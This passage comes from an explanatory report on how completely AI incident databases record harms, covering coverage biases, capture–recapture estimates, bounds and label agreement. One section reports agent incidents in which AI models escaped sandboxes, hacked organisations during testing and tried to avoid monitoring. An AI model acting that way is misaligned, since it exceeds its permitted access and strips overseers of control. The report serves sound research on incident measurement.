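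A researcher could measure the language gap directly, though laboriously, by searching a year of the Indonesian press for AI harms and checking how many have entries. The closest studies don't make this comparison. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in the Global North and the Global South, but uses only articles published in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, but doesn't record where they happened. It warns that children in under-reported regions are probably missing, which is a reasonable inference from the sources rather than a finding.

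### Famous companies

According to Agarwal and Nene, the AIID contained 657 incidents in May 2024. Tesla was the deployer in 39 of them, Facebook in 36 and Google in 28. Richards and colleagues searched the developer and deployer fields for 16 names of large technology companies and their products. At least one of these names appeared in 35 percent of the incidents, and in 68 percent of those where the same organisation had built and deployed the system.

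These companies also have an enormous number of users. A share of 35 percent could be too high or too low, depending on what share of all harmful encounters with AI involve their products. Nobody has the exposure figures needed to tell, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a company's high count may simply reflect a broad range of products.

The argument for over-representation rests on how journalists choose stories. An embarrassing answer from Google's chatbot is news in dozens of countries, while the same answer from a regional insurer's chatbot might interest a local paper at most. This can affect later research. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) checks whether companies' filings with the US securities regulator mentioned the types of risk behind 1,901 AI incidents, and warns that the share of undisclosed risks might differ for companies with less media coverage. Its sample also excludes private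 companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Differences between industries are similarly hard to interpret. Media, entertainment, sports and the arts accounted for 21 percent of AIAAIC's incidents in 2024, while banking and financial services accounted for 4 percent. Agarwal and Nene argue that telecommunications and electricity supply are under-represented, but they concede that AI incidents may be less frequent there. A power company's forecasting error might affect a whole city without any customer learning that software had made the forecast, but it is unknown whether this happens often.

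### Harms without a date

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Because both databases define an incident as a single event, Li and colleagues expect them to miss harms that build up over months or years, such as the loss of critical thinking, psychological isolation and climate damage.

In Li and colleagues' data, malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, while the resources that AI systems consume contributed to three. Environmental harms were so rare that one of the charts leaves them out. These counts fit the argument, but they don't measure how much harm is missing. Even an accurate count of events would contain few environmental entries, because a data centre's yearly water use is not an event. A larger or more careful collection would have the same gap if it used the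 same definition of an incident.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems as harms to children that rarely produce anything to report. When a teenager spends four hours a day with a chatbot and gradually stops seeing friends, there is no incident date. If the teenager is later hospitalized, the admission date can serve as one, but the database will then describe the acute harm rather than the slow one that preceded it.

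Catalogs with a wider scope include some of these cases. AIAAIC collects "issues" as well as incidents and covers job losses and environmental damage. It had 411 issues and 1,009 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Under the AIID's "single event" rule, editors can also accept a traceable series of events, and they can record "environmental quality" as the thing harmed. But a source still has to describe a bounded episode, such as a chemical spill, and that is nearly impossible when the harm is a gradual decline in students' writing.

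### People who do not speak for themselves

The catalogs do include vulnerable people. Richards and colleagues found harm to vulnerable individuals in 34 percent of the AIID's incidents, about as often as harm to users (35 percent) and to members of the public going about ordinary life (39 percent). An incident could count in more than one group. They applied the vulnerable category broadly, so it includes both elderly scam victims and groups of people that a chatbot insulted.

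These people usually appear because somebody else took up their case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports that none of the records of 1,331 child-related incidents contains a child's own account. The information always came from a third party, such as a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. This is one of the few claims about missing accounts that rest on a check of the records. The records don't show how many children were harmed without any adult taking an interest, or what the children in them would have described as the worst part.

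Companies whose AI systems cause harm seldom report it themselves. In 2023 the AIID's editors began to tag reports that contained an official response from a developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports with this tag and found that only five were proactive official statements. Most of the others recorded reactions from people such as parents and legislators, or comments that journalists had requested. Li and colleagues point out that developers have no incentive to publish problems they find during design and testing, and that people who use AI at work or university without permission have good reason to hide it.

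Incidents affecting workers can be hard to find even when a database includes them. Ledford wanted to see how AI had affected labour, but the AIID had no filter for workers. A search for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, only 11 of which concerned labour. After trying seven search terms and reading the results, Ledford identified 57 labour-related incidents among 721, or 8 percent. The OECD's monitor does label affected workers, and it returned 600 American incidents over 19 months. However, it classed 35 percent of those as future threats, whereas Ledford kept only AIID incidents in which AI had already contributed to a harm or risk at work. The difference between the 57 and the 600 may therefore reflect how the incidents were searched for as much as what the two databases contain.

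### What the editors say and try

AIID maintainers Atherton and McGregor write that the database's coverage depends on visibility, language, press freedom, legal access, institutional disclosure, editors' capacity and how easily people can search the sources. They expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms "unfolding as ordinary administration". They also tell researchers that a lack of records for a country or sector is not evidence that it had no incidents.

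The editors base this belief on years of handling submissions. The guide doesn't quantify it, so researchers cannot use it to correct a count. It does indicate the direction in which to expect most errors, which many data sources do not.

As a remedy, the guide recommends that editors check technical notices and use non-English search terms, in addition to checking local outlets and regulators' notices. It also recommends using local reporting to judge a harm, because assumptions about privacy, work or dignity from one country may not hold in another. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press shows that looking locally can improve coverage. But it did not make coverage more even, because Kosovo then had far more entries than many larger countries whose newspapers no editor had searched.

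Searches of this kind mainly improve capture. They can help an editor who reads Albanian, or uses a translation program, find an existing article, but not a wrongful refusal that nobody noticed or a face search that nobody wrote down. Laws that require reporting affect different filters. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and California has a narrower rule for a few developers of the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires the reports to be made public. An event can therefore be recorded in a government file that the public never sees, whereas anyone can look up American vehicle crashes.

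### When a failure stops being news

The chance that a given kind of failure gets recorded also changes over time. Mengesha and colleagues include novelty among the features that make an event likely to enter a database, and a failure becomes less novel each time it recurs. The national press covers the first lawyer to cite a court case invented by a chatbot, but the five-hundredth may get only a paragraph in a legal newsletter, even though that lawyer's client is no better off.

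The AI Incident Database's analysis of its own reports contains a likely example. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of self-driving cars then kept growing rapidly, while coverage of robot incidents fell sharply. The analysis suggests that journalists had shifted their attention. That seems more likely than a sudden improvement in robots, though the reports are not enough to rule that out.

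The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a declining share, and others intermittent attention. A theme's share can fall even if the number of stories about it doesn't. For example, if privacy and deepfakes were the only themes and each got 100 articles a month, a rise in deepfake coverage to 300 articles would cut privacy's share from 50 to 25 percent, even though privacy still got 100 articles.

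Familiarity can also make a failure easier to record. As people hear more about AI scams, more victims and officials will think to mention AI. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI in cybercrime, so earlier reports have no comparable figure for the 4,400 investment complaints that mention AI. Repetition can also be newsworthy. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one journalist pointed out that it was the third such crash into an emergency vehicle and asked why the company was allowed to offer an unfinished system.

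Better attribution can therefore increase the share of failures recorded while declining news coverage reduces it, and the balance will differ from one kind of harm to another. No study has yet followed one kind of failure for years against a consistent independent count to show which effect is larger, which makes trends in the catalogs harder to interpret.

Richards and colleagues worry most about harms that nobody contests. They found very few responses to incidents in which governments used AI on the public, even when the harm was as serious as a wrongful arrest, and they warn that people may come to accept such harms as a fact of life. A harm can also become too common for a list of events to be useful. Mengesha and colleagues give non-consensual sexual deepfakes as an example and recommend population surveys and platform data instead.

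## Estimating how much is missing

Researchers who know which kinds of failure tend to go unrecorded still don't know how many there are. They can't count unrecorded events directly, but two incomplete lists of the same events contain some information about those missing from both.

### Two lists and their overlap

Biologists use this idea to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists apply the same method, capture–recapture, to lists of patients, and it works for catalogs in the same way:

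estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ overlap

Suppose catalog A has 1,000 incidents, catalog B has 600, and 200 appear in both. A then contains a third of B's incidents. If A also contains a third of all incidents, the total is 3,000. The two catalogs together hold 1,400 different incidents, so another 1,600 are missing from both.

The formula only works if an incident in B is no more likely than any other to be in A, and catalogs that rely on the same news don't meet that condition. Suppose the true total is 6,000. A then holds a sixth of all incidents and would share about 100 with B if the lists were independent. The actual overlap is 200 because a story that runs in dozens of newspapers is likely to reach both catalogs. That is twice the expected overlap, so the formula gives 3,000, half the true total.

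This can happen even if the catalogs don't copy from each other. In the following invented case, which has the same totals, the two catalogs collect events separately, but both are more likely to include widely reported ones.

| Kind of event | True number | In A | In B | In both | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 175 | 1,000 |
| Barely reported | 5,000 | 500 | 250 | 25 | 5,000 |
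| All events together | 6,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 3,000 |

The formula is right for each kind of event separately but wrong by half when a researcher mixes them. Splitting the events by amount of coverage and adding the results would fix this, but the estimate for barely reported events rests on only 25 matches. Chance could easily have produced 15 or 35 matches, which would have made the estimate about 8,300 or 3,600. No version of the formula can account for events that had no chance of entering either catalog, because they don't affect the overlap.

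Some errors push the estimate up instead. If B's editors skipped events that A already had, or mainly read the press of other countries, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. The same happens if a researcher does not notice that two entries describe one event. Overlooking 50 of the 200 matches would raise the estimate from 3,000 to 4,000.

For AI incidents, dependence between the lists is probably a serious problem. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, draw on substantially overlapping sources and share the limits of news reporting. An estimate based on correctly matched entries would therefore probably be too low.

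### Merging three databases into 9,001 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* carried out most of the steps needed for such an estimate. It combined the AIID, AIAAIC's repository and AIM as they stood in early September 2026, keeping incidents recorded since the start of 2016. Software first joined records that shared an AIID number or an article's web address. A language model then screened the AIM events missing from the other two databases and removed those that involved no actual harm or in which AI played no role.

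Next, software grouped records with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart, and a language model decided which of them described the same incident. The researchers counted a continuing episode and its later lawsuits or investigations as one incident. This produced 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined. The other 6,129 came from AIM and had no match in either.

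The study's account of the merging doesn't report how many of the 2,872 incidents also had a record in AIM, which is the overlap that capture–recapture needs. It also doesn't give separate totals for the AIID and AIAAIC. The overlap can't be found by subtracting 6,129 from the 9,218 incidents AIM held in spring 2026, because the difference includes duplicates and events that failed the screening as well as matches.

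The estimate depends heavily on the unreported overlap between the lists. If the AIID and AIAAIC together serve as one list and AIM as the other, the estimated total is AIM's size divided by the share of the first list's 2,872 entries that AIM also contains.

| Share of the 2,872 also in AIM (assumed) | Overlap | Incidents in AIM | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 287 | 6,416 | about 64,000 |
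| 25% | 718 | 6,847 | about 27,000 |
| 50% | 1,436 | 7,565 | about 15,000 |
| 75% | 2,154 | 8,283 | about 11,000 |

Depending on the overlap, the merged list could contain four-fifths of the estimated total or only a seventh of it. Either way, the total would cover only the kinds of incident these databases can pick up, which would exclude, for example, a slow decline in students' writing.

Even if the researchers published the overlap, it might be too small. They instructed the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because a missed match only leaves a duplicate while a wrong match erases an incident. That is sensible for building a list, but every missed match raises a capture–recapture estimate. The 45-day limit could also cause missed matches. The AIID tries to date an incident by when the harm occurred, while AIM uses the date of the news report. Where the study had both the date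 a harm began and the date a database gave the incident, the median gap was 117 days. Records that cite the same article would still match, but others might not.

Failing to match records of the same incident makes the estimate too high, while databases' reliance on the same news coverage makes it too low, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Keeping the three databases separate would help with the second error. For example, a researcher could check whether AIM incidents that are also in the AIID are more likely than other AIM incidents to appear in AIAAIC. If they are, the lists are not independent, and the size of the difference gives some idea of how much to correct the estimate.

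### Fuller counts of one kind of harm

In a few areas, someone else keeps a much fuller count than the catalogs do, and comparing the two avoids the problem of dependence. The clearest case is the US register of automated-driving crashes, which has 1,558 reports for 2024 and 2025 combined. A crash belongs in the register if the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, put someone in hospital, killed someone or caused specified property damage.

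The AIID grew from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 1,460 in spring 2026, a gain of about 800 of all kinds. Even if all of these had been automated-driving crashes, the AIID would have recorded only about half as many as the regulator. If one in ten had been such crashes, it would have recorded about 5 percent as many. Both estimates are rough because the periods differ by a few months and some crashes have several reports. The AIID probably covers a much larger share of the minority of crashes that hurt people, which a researcher could check by matching only those crashes.

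No one keeps a register of chatbot conversations about suicide, but Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many went badly in the United States. They scaled up ChatGPT's weekly user count to cover other chatbots, which gave about 34 million American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied these counts by 0.15 percent, OpenAI's figure for the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Finally, they estimated from OpenAI's test results that the chatbot responded badly about 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year.

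The result was about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024, or one per 1.2 million conversations, and 12 for 2025, or one per 330,000. These ratios show how rarely this behaviour leads to a harm that somebody reports. They do not measure how many incidents the AIID missed, because a bad reply with no further consequence would not normally count as an incident.

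The estimate of 4 million is also uncertain because it depends on people using other chatbots as they use ChatGPT, and on those chatbots responding about as well. OpenAI also made its test conversations deliberately difficult, so chatbots may do better in ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues allow for a factor-of-two error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 to 8 million. Even 2 million is far more than volunteers could enter one by one.

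A more complete register is of little use if it does not record whether AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues looked for AI-enabled cyberattacks that led to data breaches at large financial organisations. The AIID had one match for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year, while AIM had three and four. Verizon's yearly reviews recorded 927 and then 1,300 confirmed breaches at financial and insurance organisations of all sizes, but no available source records which of those breaches involved attackers using AI.

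Narrowing the data to large organisations made the problem worse. The number of breaches fell from 117 to 50, which Mengesha and colleagues attribute to noise and to changes in which firms and agencies gave Verizon data. They concluded that the evidence could not establish a trend. The same evidence also can't be used to estimate what share of AI-enabled breaches the AIID misses.

### What AI companies find in their own records

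The largest reported gap concerns AI agents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving the companies' most advanced models. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who described incidents in which a model did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping from a sandbox (a closed test environment), hijacking a website or trying to avoid monitoring.

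According to Mills, the count includes both failed and successful attempts, from internal tests and real use. Most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

The counts published that same summer are much smaller. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported that Anthropic found the three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by two models. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in mid-September, the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).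 The company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

Much of the difference between three and tens of thousands comes from what people counted. Three break-ins in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. Mills also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of certain test runs, or one in 67. At that rate, 141,000 runs would produce more than 2,000 attempts. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differed and the 1.5 percent comes from tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. But it shows that a company running hundreds of thousands of tests can have tens of thousands of episodes without many successful break-ins.

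Most of these episodes would not belong in the AIID, whose rules generally leave out failures that stay inside testing. If the companies were investigating 30,000 episodes and one in 1,000 involved outside harm or a credible near harm, the AIID would gain 30 incidents. If one in 20 did, it would gain 1,500 and roughly double in size. Nobody outside the companies can tell which rate is closer to the truth, and Mills's sources said that many episodes had yet to become public.

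The comparison is also harder because the two sources use different units. Incident 1633 in the AI Incident Database has four reports, one of which is the UK institute's own account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. A single entry may cover several of the 19 actions, so subtracting the number of entries from 19 would overstate how many actions the database is missing.

The companies' own counts are also incomplete. Anthropic found its three break-ins by going back through old runs, and announced them only days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. Mills's sources expected the total to grow. Companies have much better access than journalists to what their agents do, but their counts still depend on how hard they have looked.

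### Bounds when there is nothing to compare with

A researcher who has no second list or fuller register can still work out how wrong a result might be. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest using Manski bounds and the E-value for this in incident databases. They explain how each would apply but do not calculate either from real incidents.

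Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski, start by assuming nothing about the missing cases. Let *p* be the share of recorded incidents that have some feature, and *ρ* the fraction of all incidents that went unrecorded. At one extreme none of the unrecorded incidents has the feature, and at the other all of them do:

(1 − ρ) × p ≤ true share ≤ (1 − ρ) × p + ρ

Richards and colleagues found the names of large technology companies or their products in 35 percent of AIID incidents. If half of all incidents went unrecorded, the true share is between 17.5 and 67.5 percent. If 90 percent went unrecorded, it is between 3.5 and 93.5 percent, which is almost no information. The width of the range equals the unrecorded fraction, so a larger database narrows the range only if it records a larger share of incidents.

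Adding an assumption can narrow the range a lot. Journalists prefer stories about famous companies, so unrecorded incidents probably involve those companies no more often than recorded ones do. If so, the upper limit falls to 35 percent, and with 90 percent of incidents missing, the true share is between 3.5 and 35 percent.

Bounds on a comparison widen even faster. Srivastava and Sah want to know whether failures cause harm more often when an AI system acts without human review. In their invented lending example, 85 percent of failures cause harm in a highly automated system and 15 percent do when people review the decisions, a gap of 70 percentage points. Suppose these percentages came from a database that missed the same fraction of failures in both groups:

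0.70 × (1 − ρ) − ρ ≤ true gap ≤ 0.70 × (1 − ρ) + ρ

If 20 percent of failures are missing, the true gap is between 36 and 76 points, so automation clearly makes harm more likely. Once about 41 percent are missing, the data can't be used to tell which system is more dangerous, and with half missing, the range runs from −15 to 85 points. Incident databases probably miss far more than 41 percent of failures, because they leave out most mistakes that somebody corrected in time. Srivastava and Sah therefore recommend getting companies' own records of near misses instead of relying only on public databases.

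The E-value deals with hidden common causes. Suppose recorded injuries per million uses are twice as high for fully automated systems as for systems with human review. The reason might be that more of the automated systems operate on roads, where any mistake is more likely to hurt somebody. The E-value is the smallest strength that such a hidden factor would need in order to explain the whole difference:

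E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the observed risk ratio, here 2, which gives an E-value of about 3.4. To explain the whole doubling, being on the road would have to be associated with at least a 3.4-fold difference in both the chance that a system is fully automated and the chance of injury. Weaker associations could explain only part of it. For a risk ratio of 1.2, the E-value is only about 1.7, so a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the whole increase.

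The E-value can be falsely reassuring about selection bias, though. If journalists are twice as likely to report an injury when no human was in control, the catalog will show a risk ratio of 2 even if the two kinds of system are equally safe. The E-value for that ratio is 3.4, although a twofold difference in reporting is enough to produce it. Reporting could easily differ that much in catalogs that rely on news, so researchers should use the E-value to check for hidden causes and examine the inclusion probabilities separately.

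When estimating the number of events rather than their mix, Mengesha and colleagues use the recorded total as a lower limit. This made almost no difference to the result in their study of chatbots and self-harm, where the lower limit for 2024 was two and the estimate was 2.4 million.

The software that read the AIID entries put the recorded harm for 2025 at between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of it from two composite narratives. One of these was based on OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure, so this "lower limit" is itself partly an estimate. Counting only the entries about individual people would give six, which is low but much more reliable. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate if the highest plausible number is more than 100 times the lowest.

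### What mandatory reports will make public

Laws that require companies to report incidents could replace some of this guesswork, but under the main ones the reports go to governments. The table follows the summary by Mengesha and colleagues, who found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting rules as of May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Duty to publish individual reports |
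|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | None |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | None |

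The EU's rules cover the most companies. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports go to different authorities, that nobody is responsible for combining them, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms most people would consider serious. A false claim about psychedelic mushrooms in one patient's notes would probably fall outside that definition. The AI Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but does not specify how to analyse the data.

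The two state laws apply to the companies behind the agent incidents, but they probably cover only a small part of what those companies were investigating. A successful break-in might count as a security breach or a loss of control, but a failed attempt to leave a sandbox probably would not.

California's law also provides for a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary. A reliable total would be useful even for this narrow class of incidents, but outsiders could not match the incidents to catalog entries without details of each case. The authorities could do the matching themselves and publish only the size of the overlap, which would give researchers a capture–recapture estimate without identifying any company.

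US securities filings are public, but companies reported in them fewer than 2 percent of the incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* checked. The public crash register remains the exception. Mengesha and colleagues do not expect current or forthcoming AI laws to add much public data, so researchers will have to keep estimating most kinds of harm from the news.

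## Duplicates, event boundaries and disagreement over labels

Anyone who compares two lists has to decide which entries describe the same incident, and so what counts as one incident. A robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two articles about the accident. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, and according to the other, 24 were sent to hospital. The AIID attaches both articles to a single entry, Incident 2. That entry adds one to the database's total, as does Incident 1695, in which a scribe added one false claim to one patient's notes.

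### Same event, variant or campaign

Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, articles belong to the same incident if they describe the same event, even when later ones add victims or correct the figures. A separate event can be a variant of a known incident if it involves the same AI system, substantially similar causes and similar harms. The table applies the rules to invented sequels to the scribe story.

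| A later source describes | Default treatment | New incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A health regulator's finding about the same patient's notes | Another report on Incident 1695 | 0 |
| The same scribe inventing drug use in another patient's notes | A variant of Incident 1695 | 0 |
| A different scribe leaving out an allergy, after which the patient falls ill | A new incident, perhaps linked as "related" | 1 |
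| A fraud ring cloning doctors' voices to cheat patients in three countries | One incident for the campaign, and possibly others for well-documented individual cases | 1 or more |
| A study finding false claims in 1 percent of scribes' notes | An issue | 0 |

Editors can call an event a variant only if they know which system was involved. If nobody has named the AI scribe in one of two similar stories, editors should usually record two related incidents. If the product is named in both, the same stories could become one incident and one variant, so better reporting can lower the incident count. Editors may also record a repeat event as a separate incident when listing it as a variant would hide something important, such as a different institution's response.

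McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced variants in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) because editors could not process every repetition of a failure by hand. Their example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The AIID had received at least nine reports about these systems but had not opened an incident, because no misidentification was known. If someone released a record of every misidentification, the first would become an incident and the rest its variants, each labeled with the incident's number, a point and the variant's number. McGregor and colleagues expected text and image generators to produce thousands of variants.

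Grouping similar harmful events into one incident saves a lot of work, but it means the number of incidents lies somewhere between the number of harmful events and the number of different ways systems fail. A chatbot that gives 5,000 people the same dangerous advice could add one incident, while five chatbots that each mislead one person could add five.

Coordinated campaigns can instead inflate the count. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a campaign as one incident and also give a separate entry to a part of it that has, for example, its own victim, date or consequence. The same article can support both entries. Editors should link the two and should not create an entry for every post or image, but adding up incidents still counts part of the campaign twice. The current version of the guide, from October 2026, is the first to state this rule explicitly, so older entries may not follow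 it.

### Cases without clear edges

Some cases are hard to divide into separate incidents under any rules. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents and identified those that were hard to handle with the editing method.

Incident 101 is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, although each family's experience could count as a separate incident.

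Repeated failures cause a different problem, because they can be grouped into one incident or listed separately. Incident 711 covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports on such crashes often lack the technical details an editor would need to tell them apart. Other Tesla crashes have their own entries, including a tunnel pile-up after a car braked suddenly (Incident 434). In a count of incidents, a crash with its own entry can therefore count more than twelve times as much as one grouped under Incident 711.

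In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result. No individual viewer was clearly harmed, but Paeth and colleagues argue that polarised political debate harms society, and the AIID includes such cases. They concede that such incidents are perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

Often the necessary facts are missing. Journalists rarely know how a system was configured or how many people it affected. The company may not know either, if it kept poor logs or somebody destroyed them. Even compulsory reporting would leave some uncertainty, because nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

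Paeth and colleagues include editors of the database, so they are well placed to know where its rules fail. Their cases show how a count can go wrong, but they do not say how many of the 750 incidents have unclear boundaries, so the size of the error cannot be estimated from their cases.

### Seventy-seven matches and three cases

An AIID editor can attach a lawsuit to the entry for a death two years earlier. AIM, the OECD's monitor, may open a separate entry for the lawsuit because it falls outside AIM's four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues expect this to noticeably affect AIM's counts, because news about an incident often continues for months or years.

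Such splitting can create a false trend. Suppose 10 people are harmed each year, and each case makes the news immediately and again a year later, when the family sues. A monitor that never connects the two stories would record 10 entries in the first year and 20 in the second, although the number of people harmed stayed the same.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both the AIID and AIM for bad chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm. In AIM, they filtered for American entries that involved chatbots or generated content and resulted in death, injury or psychological harm, then inspected the matches.

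| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |

Mengesha and colleagues removed composite narratives and duplicates from AIM's 77 matches for 2025, and only 4 percent remained. Most of the 77 concerned either actual self-harm and the lawsuits that followed, or the general tendency of chatbots to respond badly. Both kinds of story probably became more common as cases reached the courts and journalists took up the subject.

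AIM's raw figures rose almost tenfold, but after cleaning, the number of individual cases tripled in both databases. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one more AIM case in 2024 would have halved AIM's increase. Still, the cleaning showed that most of AIM's apparent growth came from something other than new cases.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a database is probably a reasonable lower bound for most harms even if it counts some incidents twice, because so many go unreported. This is surely right for bad chatbot replies, which they estimate number in the millions. The assumption is riskier for deaths and serious injuries, because the press covers them much more fully. A researcher who took 77 as the minimum number of people physically harmed, for example, would be relying on entries that concerned about four people after cleaning.

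An entry can also represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms for the AIID's 12 matches in 2025 by giving each entry a lowest and a highest plausible number and adding these up. Judging by the round numbers, two composite narratives contributed 10,000 to 110,000 and the other ten entries contributed 14 to 25. A researcher could therefore count 6 individual cases, 12 entries or as many as 110,025 estimated harms from the same 12 entries.

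In one search for AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms, two AIID entries represented 11 to 42 breaches. Anyone comparing two years should therefore first check what an entry represents in each.

### Linking reports by software

Editors match articles to incidents by hand, so two editors may match the same article differently, and the work grows with the database. Russo and colleagues tested whether software could help, using an October 2024 snapshot of the AIID with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. Their program converts the text of a report and of every incident into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks the incidents by how closely they resemble the report.

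The program trained on three-quarters of the reports and was tested on 475 others. The right incident was among its first three suggestions for 98.2 percent of the test reports and, judging by the other reported scores, came first for about 95 percent. An older method based on shared words put the right incident in the top three for only 58.4 percent. When the program was given only headlines instead of the full text, its success rate fell to 77.2 percent.

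In a second experiment, Russo and colleagues added the training reports in chronological order to imitate a growing database. The right incident appeared in the top three 92.1 percent of the time with 571 training reports and 95.3 percent with 2,855. They describe the improvement as consistent, but the figure dropped to 88.3 percent at the third of the five steps.

These results are very good for finding candidates, which is how Russo and colleagues propose to use the program, but they do not show that it could replace an editor. Every test report belonged to an incident already on the list, so the program never had to recognise a new event. New events are common in practice. Each of the 815 incidents needed a first report, so about a fifth of the 3,805 reports must have arrived when there was no incident to link them to. For each of these, a program that always suggests the closest match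 would offer the editor an old incident.

The test also treats the editors' past decisions as correct, so if they had split one campaign into three incidents, the program would score well by reproducing the split. The program can reduce the searching editors do, but they still have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins.

### How Cohen's kappa works

Researchers label each entry with details such as the type of harm and the organisation responsible. To check the labels, they often have two coders work through the same entries separately, for example deciding whether each one involves fraud. They then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the coders agree beyond what chance would produce.

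| | Coder B: fraud | Coder B: not fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: fraud | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Coder A: not fraud | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The coders agree on 85 entries. However, if each had assigned their fraud labels at random, both would have chosen "fraud" for 5 percent of entries (20 percent of 25 percent) and "not fraud" for 60 percent (80 percent of 75 percent). Chance alone would therefore produce 65 percent agreement.

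kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

The correction matters most for rare labels. Suppose each coder marks five of the 100 entries as environmental harm, but they have only one in common. They still agree on 92 entries, the one both marked and the 91 neither did. Chance agreement is 90.5 percent, so kappa is only about 0.16. Reporting only "92 percent agreement" would hide that the coders agreed on just one of the nine entries that either of them marked.

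A kappa above 0.6 is commonly called "substantial" and one above 0.8 "almost perfect", but these names are little help in judging whether the labels are good enough for a particular purpose. The coders in the first example have a kappa of 0.57 and disagree about whether the catalog contains 20 cases of fraud or 25. That difference may be fine for a rough overview but not for measuring a 10 percent rise.

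### Agreement between human and model coders

Language models now do much of the labelling, so studies compare them with people and with each other. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident, a human coder checked 100, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a tenth of the incidents. The comparison between the two models covers three runs, so the table gives ranges. Mengesha and colleagues used an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to decide whether AIID entries fitted a question, and compared its answers with those of three or four people.

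| Study | Label | Two humans | Model and human | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose Risks Count?* | All labels together | – | 0.92 | – |
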